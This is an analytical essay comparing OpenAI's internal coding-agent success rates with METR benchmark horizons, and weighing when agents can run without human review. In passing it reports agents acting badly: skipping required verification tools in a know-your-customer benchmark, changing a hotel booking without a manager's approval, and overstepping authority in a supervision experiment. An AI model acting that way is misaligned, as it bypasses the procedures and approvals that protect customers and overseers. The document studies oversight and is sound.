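Benchmark designers choose tasks with clear goals and results that a program can check, but much of the work people give to agents has neither. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often coding agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. The rates are well below those expected from METR's benchmark horizons.

### How OpenAI counts a success

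OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the first version of the method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The success rate excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier can't establish. If 100 tasks included 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unknown outcomes, OpenAI would report a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

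In that version, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in to help. Researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so the announcement doesn't mean that agents can do days of research alone.

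A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18 with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

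The kind of work seems to matter even more than its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which could explain some of the difference. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% of inference tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded with a researcher's help.

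### The horizons these rates imply

The four rates in the table are enough for a rough estimate of the 50% and 80% horizons. The estimates below assume task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups (the geometric mean of each group's limits) and fit a logistic curve like METR's to the two points for each month.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth | Doubling time |
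|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | ×3.6 | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | ×2.6 | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | ×1.3 | 19 months |

The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, so the ratio between them rose from 4 to 8. Taken at face value, this is a clear gap between the two trends, much larger than the one in METR's benchmark results over the two years from early 2024.

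However, the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, since all four success rates are below 50% and the shortest tasks behind them take two hours. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and limited the 80% horizon. Worse performance on the longer tasks would therefore have raised the estimate. If agents had completed 30% of those tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16.

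Sixteen minutes is also in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the length of METR's tasks has little effect on their difficulty. The October curve predicts 73% success on half-hour tasks. If the success rate stayed at 73% down to two-minute tasks, the 80% horizon would be about one minute, and a gain of seven percentage points across that range would raise it to 30 minutes.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

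In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares each company's internal 80% horizon with horizons that others have extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. These extrapolations estimate the horizon METR would find for a model with a given ECI score. Naam also compares the internal horizons with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress.

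| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the leading edge on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published rates roughly support its figure, since the October curve gives 16 minutes. The published rates also fit Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, though his claim covers a shorter period than the table above.

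Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's own conclusions are at least compatible with a short horizon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved, although agents are automating some parts. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists Google's two thresholds for AI-driven machine-learning research, automation and acceleration, as not reached. However, an agent with a horizon much longer than nine minutes could still fall short of both.

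### Problems on the benchmark side

Naam's addendum discusses the objection that ECI might not be the best measure, which matters most for his largest ratios. METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until the spring, so little firm data supported an ECI estimate of 26.7 hours. The figure appears in a passage about 80% success, but it almost equals the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found as the longest 50% horizon with METR's newer, harder tasks. METR has usually found 50% horizons to be 5 to 10 times as long as 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would require a 50% horizon of at least 134 hours.

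A 50% horizon of 27 hours would instead give an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 5.4 hours, which is still 14 to 27 times Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI. By this standard, his ratio of 33 for matching models is only a little high, while 133 is probably several times too high.

Another objection in the addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons fall so far short of the leading edge, but not why they fall short of the ECI estimates for matching models. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This share can't be converted into a success rate, because "led" means that Claude completed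 most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

Most of the gap between benchmark and workplace results exists even without the stricter threshold. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, says OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means.

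### Whose hours count

One possible explanation is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI says only that its estimates are the time a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it counts as one hour would count as several hours in METR's tests.

The contractors in Kwa and colleagues' small comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 50% horizon by these factors gives 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. Naam's 12 minutes becomes 1 to 3.6 hours, which overlaps with the 2.7 to 5.4 hours estimated from METR's results. ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's human times could shift its horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is much smaller than this correction would be.

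So the gap in level could be mostly a difference in units, but nobody has timed OpenAI's researchers and outside contractors on the same delegated tasks. A constant conversion factor can't make one horizon grow more slowly than another, so it doesn't affect Naam's claim about growth.

The evidence against him on growth is mixed. Benjamin Todd points out that in METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, but none of those tasks was as messy as new research. OpenAI's success rates imply a 50% horizon that doubles every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. However, the success rates have changed in ways that may not reflect the agents' ability at all.

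### Impossible tasks and changes in what people delegate

Some delegated tasks may be impossible for the agent, because the bug it is asked to fix lies in another team's system or because the researcher left out a fact it needs. Naam's addendum also responds to this objection. Impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon especially at high success rates. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, excluding them from the October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and a similar correction would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

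That still leaves a wide gap. The impossible tasks shouldn't count as evidence that a model is erratic, but a manager who wants to know how often an agent will return finished work has to include them, because people can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

The tasks have also changed over time. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work. Grouping tasks by estimated human time should remove the effect of length, but a three-hour task from October may still be vaguer or harder than one from March. In that case, the agents improved more than the success rates show.

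Researchers may equally have learned which tasks agents do well, as The Rundown AI notes. The September report found especially large increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, and monitoring later turned out to have the 79% success rate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grows from half of these tasks to three-quarters, the overall success rate rises from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its comparison between March and October doesn't isolate changes in capability. OpenAI could isolate them by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

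### Finished is not the same as correct

An agent that works without interruption may still produce bad work. A researcher may not notice a mistake until weeks later, or may accept a clumsy result because fixing it isn't worth the time. According to The Rundown AI, some of the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean the agent did poor work, since a researcher may step in only because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

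Benchmarks avoid the problem of interruptions, but their automatic graders can pass bad work. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm grades it. A test can confirm that a function returns the right number, but it usually can't check whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether the agent solved the problem the user had in mind.

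If holistic graders reject some work that passes the tests, an agent's real success rate is below its benchmark score even on the benchmark's own tasks. When the defects that tests miss are as common in short tasks as in long ones, they limit the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, just as impossible tasks do. OpenAI's classifier looks for the actual outcome of a task, so part of Naam's gap may come from stricter grading rather than harder work.

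Some research tasks have no automatic test. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

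Agents with these success rates are evidently still useful to researchers who can check and steer them. In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day on average. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

### What one attempt per task can show

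OpenAI's rates are better than a benchmark for predicting how often its researchers will have to step in when they delegate a new task of a familiar kind. But they give almost no evidence about whether an agent would succeed again at the same task, because each task has only one recorded attempt.

Knowing the success rate for each kind of work narrows the possible range of pass^8 only slightly. With equal numbers of monitoring and inference tasks, and success rates of 79% and 25%, pass^8 is about 8% if every task of the same kind has the same chance of success. It is 52%, the same as the average success rate, if the agent always completes some tasks and always fails the others. OpenAI's published rates fit both cases equally well.

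For the same reason, the flat 80% horizon doesn't show that agents have remained erratic. They may have begun to succeed on some long tasks every time while still failing certain short ones every time. To find out, OpenAI could save the state of the code whenever a researcher delegates a task, then run a sample of the tasks several more times from that point. The extra attempts would be harder to judge than to run, because a researcher's later work often reveals whether a result was good, and that work would build on only one attempt.

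## What the gap implies for running agents without supervision

The usual argument for having people check an agent's work is that unreviewed work needs a high success rate and agents fall short of it. The argument also assumes that nobody can easily tell which results are wrong, that agents that fail in benchmarks will also fail in real use, and, less obviously, that reviewers will catch the mistakes. Whether all this is true depends on the job, especially on how serious a failure would be.

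### Which decisions depend on pass^k

If an airline's agent handles 1,000 customers with unrelated requests, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × (1 − average success rate). At an average of 60%, the steady agent and the erratic agent from the earlier example would each fail about 400 customers. The airline doesn't need pass^k to estimate how many complaints to expect.

Consistency matters when the same workflow recurs. Suppose an accounting firm has an agent close its clients' books every night. If the agent has a 95% chance of success with each client each night, only 21% of clients have no failures in a 30-night month. If the agent instead always succeeds for 95% of clients and always fails for the other 5%, its average success rate is the same, but 95% of clients have no failures all month, and the firm can stop using the agent for the others after the first night.

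Consistency can also matter when steps are chained. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of ten steps completes the whole job about 60% of the time. An agent that always completes 95% of steps and always fails the others also finishes about 60% of jobs if the ten steps are chosen at random. It does better only if the job's designer knows which steps it always completes and uses only those.

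In the third case, a company tests an agent on a workflow and puts it to work if it passes. The chance that the agent will succeed again is pass^2 divided by its average success rate. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, this is about 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 86% for GPT-5.4. A company that tried every workflow once and kept those that passed would therefore see more than twice as many failures with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-5.4 has the higher average.

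An agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modelled on "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities. Agents reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without running any of the verification tools that the procedure required. Such an agent could approve an honest client in every trial, giving it a perfect pass^k on that task, and then approve a client with forged papers that the tools would have detected. The proposed remedy is a server that gives the agent one step of the procedure at a time and records what it does, which makes the agent less autonomous but more predictable.

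### The break-even success rate

Suppose a success gains V and a failure costs L. If the agent's success rate is p, the average result per task is

p × V − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when

p > L / (V + L)

If an agent earns $10 per success and loses $200 per failure, it must succeed more than 95% of the time to make money. If a failure costs only $5, a success rate of about 33% is enough to break even. Claude Opus 5 averages 66.5% on Thinkingbox. At that rate, it would lose about $60 per task when failures cost $200 and earn about $5 per task when they cost $5, so whether it falls short depends on the cost of failure.

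In his note for METR, Kwa describes tasks that need a success rate of 98% or more as ones where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. By the formula above, a 98% requirement means a failure loses 49 times as much as a success gains. Kwa also warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If the agent fails half as often but each failure loses the company twice as much, the total loss is unchanged.

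The break-even rate compares using the agent with leaving the task undone. Most companies can also have someone review the agent's work. Suppose a review costs R and catches a share d of failures before they do any harm. The average result per task becomes

p × V − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L − R

and reviewing is better than not reviewing when

(1 − p) × d × L > R

The next table assumes that a success gains $10 and that a $2 review catches 80% of failures without rejecting any good work.

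| Best choice | If a failure costs $200 | If a failure costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the agent | success rate below 84% | below 27% |
| Use it with review | 84% to 98.75% | 27% to 50% |
| Use it without review | above 98.75% | above 50% |

On the $200 job, the agent breaks even without review at a 95% success rate, but the company should keep reviewing its work until the rate reaches 98.75%, because below that rate a review saves more than it costs. The break-even formula alone is therefore too lenient a test for unsupervised deployment when review is cheap and effective.

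Review helps little when reviewers miss most failures. If they catch only 30%, the agent has to succeed almost 95% of the time to be worth using on the $200 job even with review, and above 96.7% the reviews cost more than they save.

The other alternative is an employee, who also makes mistakes. Suppose she costs $4 per task and gets 2% of them wrong. On the $200 job, the company then earns $1.80 per task. An unreviewed agent that costs almost nothing to run earns the same at a success rate of 96.1%, even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Few companies seem able to make this comparison. Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of teams with agents in use had compared them with existing software or human workers, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

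### Spotting failures before they do harm

When an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, a company can keep those tasks away from it. If a company with Thinkingbox's mix of work delegated only the tasks that an agent had passed in all 20 trials, it could give 46% of the work to GPT-6 Astra or 25% to GPT-5.4. This screening doesn't help with the erratic agent, because its success rate on the remaining tasks will still be 60%.

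With real customers, the screening has to be coarser, such as sorting requests by department. Claude Opus 4.6 does far worse on Thinkingbox's insurance tasks than on the retail ones, so giving it no insurance tasks would prevent many failures. But the model's 69% success rate on retail tasks is still far too low for the $200 job.

Giving an agent only low-paying jobs may limit the damage from each failure, but it won't necessarily make failures rarer. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a task pays and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

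Another option is to ask the agent how confident it is and review the doubtful cases. This works only if the agent is more confident in its correct results than in its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports about 70% confidence in every bug it flags. Even if 70% of the bugs are real, the scores don't help programmers decide which ones to check.

Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and staff review the 200 results in which it is least confident. If its confidence is unrelated to its success, those 200 will include about 20 of the 100 failures, and the unreviewed results will still have a 10% failure rate. If those 200 include 80 of the failures, the unreviewed failure rate falls to 2.5%, low enough to make money on the $200 job. The Princeton study found that agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not improved on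 GAIA's open-ended questions, so a company would have to test this ability on its own work before relying on it.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second language model to score each result. They send low-scoring results to experts and also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, they would not find out how many failures the scoring model misses.

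Failures are also easier to spot in some fields than in others. Coding agents get quick feedback because their programs either compile and pass tests or don't. Pan and colleagues contrast them with AI agents used in insurance, whose mistakes may emerge only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

The code-editor company Cursor has automated part of the review. Its editor lets safe commands through, runs others in an isolated environment, and passes the remaining actions to a classifier, which blocks about 4% of those it sees. The agent can then try a less risky approach, and only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption for the user. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the system lets through. The classifier was also inconsistent at first, and Cursor ran it repeatedly to find the cases where its decisions varied. A classifier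 that looks for risky commands also won't detect a safe command that produces the wrong answer.

### The cost of proving a low failure rate

A company that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work needs evidence that the agent rarely fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. An agent must therefore succeed about 300 times in a row to establish with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. For other low failure rates, the number of successes needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

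| Success rate to establish | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 299 trials if the agent never fails, and 473 if it fails once. Good agents will often fail the 299-trial test, since an agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing it without a failure.

By this standard, even Thinkingbox's 20 trials per task are few. Twenty successes out of 20 show only that the success rate on a task is above 86%, which is not enough to justify running the $200 job without review. The agent also passed some tasks every time by luck, so a company that selected tasks for their perfect records would need fresh trials to confirm the choice.

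Which trials to run depends on how the agent will be used. An airline with many unrelated customers needs about 300 requests drawn at random from its real traffic, because repeating 15 requests 20 times each would show little about how the agent handles other requests. A firm with one recurring workflow needs 300 runs of that workflow, and a firm with 50 such workflows needs 15,000 runs to learn as much about each. Someone also has to grade the results, which would take 50 hours for 300 results at ten minutes each.

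Supervised use can supply some of this evidence, since every result that an expert checks and accepts unchanged counts as a success. But the evidence goes out of date when the company changes the model. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break workflows built around old ones, and that some teams keep the old models running for this reason.

Testing alone can't prove that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Establishing that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. The agency also regulates how engineers build the system, for example by requiring that flight-critical software run deterministically.

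### From test results to real use

Benchmark scores can overstate how well an agent will do at work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and flights. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original requests and 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests, added irrelevant details or had the user correct a detail partway through. On the $200 job, that drop would turn an average gain of about $3.50 per task into a loss of about $15. The test was small and the model is now old, so the drop may be a different size for current agents, but even a small drop can matter when a job requires a high success rate.

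Scores can also be too low. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two. Much of the work a company would delegate is more routine. But developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so models may do better on those tasks than on otherwise similar work, which could make scores too high. In OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks, success rates were well below those on METR's benchmark, which suggests that scores are more often too high than too low, at least for research.

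Companies' own tests don't establish that an agent is reliable enough to run unsupervised either. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organizations test AI before release, 61% knew of at least one agent or language-model feature that had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen, since even an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks will almost certainly fail at least once in 5,000.

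### How companies supervise their agents

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in live or pilot use. Of the agents in use, 47% took fewer than five steps before a person stepped in. In 16 of 20 case studies, the agent followed a sequence of tasks its developers had set in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

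Pan and colleagues report that reliability is developers' biggest problem, and that teams still get agents to customers by limiting the harm a failure can do. One agent investigates outages and writes bug reports but can't change the live system. Others can write changes, but only in a copy that has to pass rule-based checks first. Many teams start with their own employees as users, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by. In terms of the break-even formula, these teams have mostly reduced L instead of waiting for p to rise.

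Those responses date from 2025, and companies have since given agents more freedom, though surveys differ on how much. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) graded the most advanced use at 12 companies on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, using assistants for tasks like writing and explaining code. Four were at level 2, using agents for bounded tasks, and one was at level 3. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in a July survey let agents look things up but not act.

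Surveys of technology and business leaders give a different picture. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. These results may not conflict with the others, because a company may allow a few low-risk actions and still review everything important. More specific questions produce lower numbers. About three in ten of the organizations in Zorz's article would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking. In Plumb's article, 32% of the organizations that use autonomous agents already allow some low-risk changes without human review.

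Some companies may be reconsidering whether to let agents run without human approval. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of agent-using organizations that expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups, so part of the change may come from who answered.

Companies intervene when agents go wrong. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% of whom let agents make or approve material business decisions. Nearly all of them (99%) had seen at least one problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past year, though the survey didn't measure how serious these were. Only 6% of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Among organizations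 that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with such controls said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The controls may not be the cause of this difference, because organizations that invest in them may also be more careful in other ways.

Listing what each agent may do is an inexpensive way to limit damage, but it gets little use. When the decision-makers in Zorz's article named their two main controls on AI, about a quarter chose such a list, which put it last. Instructions built into the AI itself ranked near the top. An agent that behaves unpredictably may ignore its instructions, but it can't get past a restriction that other software enforces.

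### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A human reviewer helps only if she notices what is wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its authority, a person had explicitly approved the action. Having people write general rules in advance worked even less well than having them or an automated reviewer judge each action.

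*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers check approval requests less carefully when the requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. For example, if a reviewer who would otherwise catch 80% of errors catches only 30% because she has to approve every small step, her reviews slow the agent down without making it much safer.

From 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners not only approve individual actions but also set limits in advance, watch the agent as it works or check the result afterward. How closely they look depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they have and the possible consequences of an action. Checking afterward works well for unreleased code, but not for a payment that has already gone out. Salerno and colleagues also caution that a long record of approvals may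 reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants the agent to stop asking for approval.

### How much reliability to require

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They suggest that organizations set minimum consistency and safety scores for moving an agent from an isolated pilot to real use, with stricter limits on destructive operations such as deleting files. They add that high scores alone should not be enough, since companies could use them to justify deploying an agent too early.

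Before letting an agent run unsupervised, a company could require a minimum pass^k on the workflows it plans to delegate, or enough consecutive successes to establish the success rate it needs. A minimum outcome consistency score would be a poor choice, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. From nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built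 on its models, Anthropic estimates that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where checking is unusually easy, as Anthropic acknowledges. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest ones (87%). Irreversible actions can affect many tasks even if they are a small share of all actions. If they were spread randomly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as emailing customers, which would make the risk lower for most tasks and higher for those.

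The two positions can be reconciled. An agent needs a higher success rate when it has more autonomy, because people review less of its work, and a lower one when its actions are reversible and easy to check, because failures do less harm. An agent that tries overnight to repair a copy of a program can be worth running without any supervision at a 33% success rate, because a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. An agent that issues refunds may need a success rate above 95%, even if a person glances at its work.

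Several proposals therefore adjust supervision to the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approving every action is already hard to sustain and describes a move toward "graduated autonomy", in which operators choose the form of oversight based on the task's length and stakes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one common design, in which the agent runs freely until it reaches an irreversible action, sensitive data or a step where it has low confidence, and then waits for a person.

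At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% irreversible actions, a person who approved only those actions would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read carefully. The reviewer would also need to see the steps that led to each request. In the Thinkingbox case where Qwen3.8-27B changed a hotel booking without the manager's approval, a reviewer who saw only the proposed refund would have had no reason to stop it.
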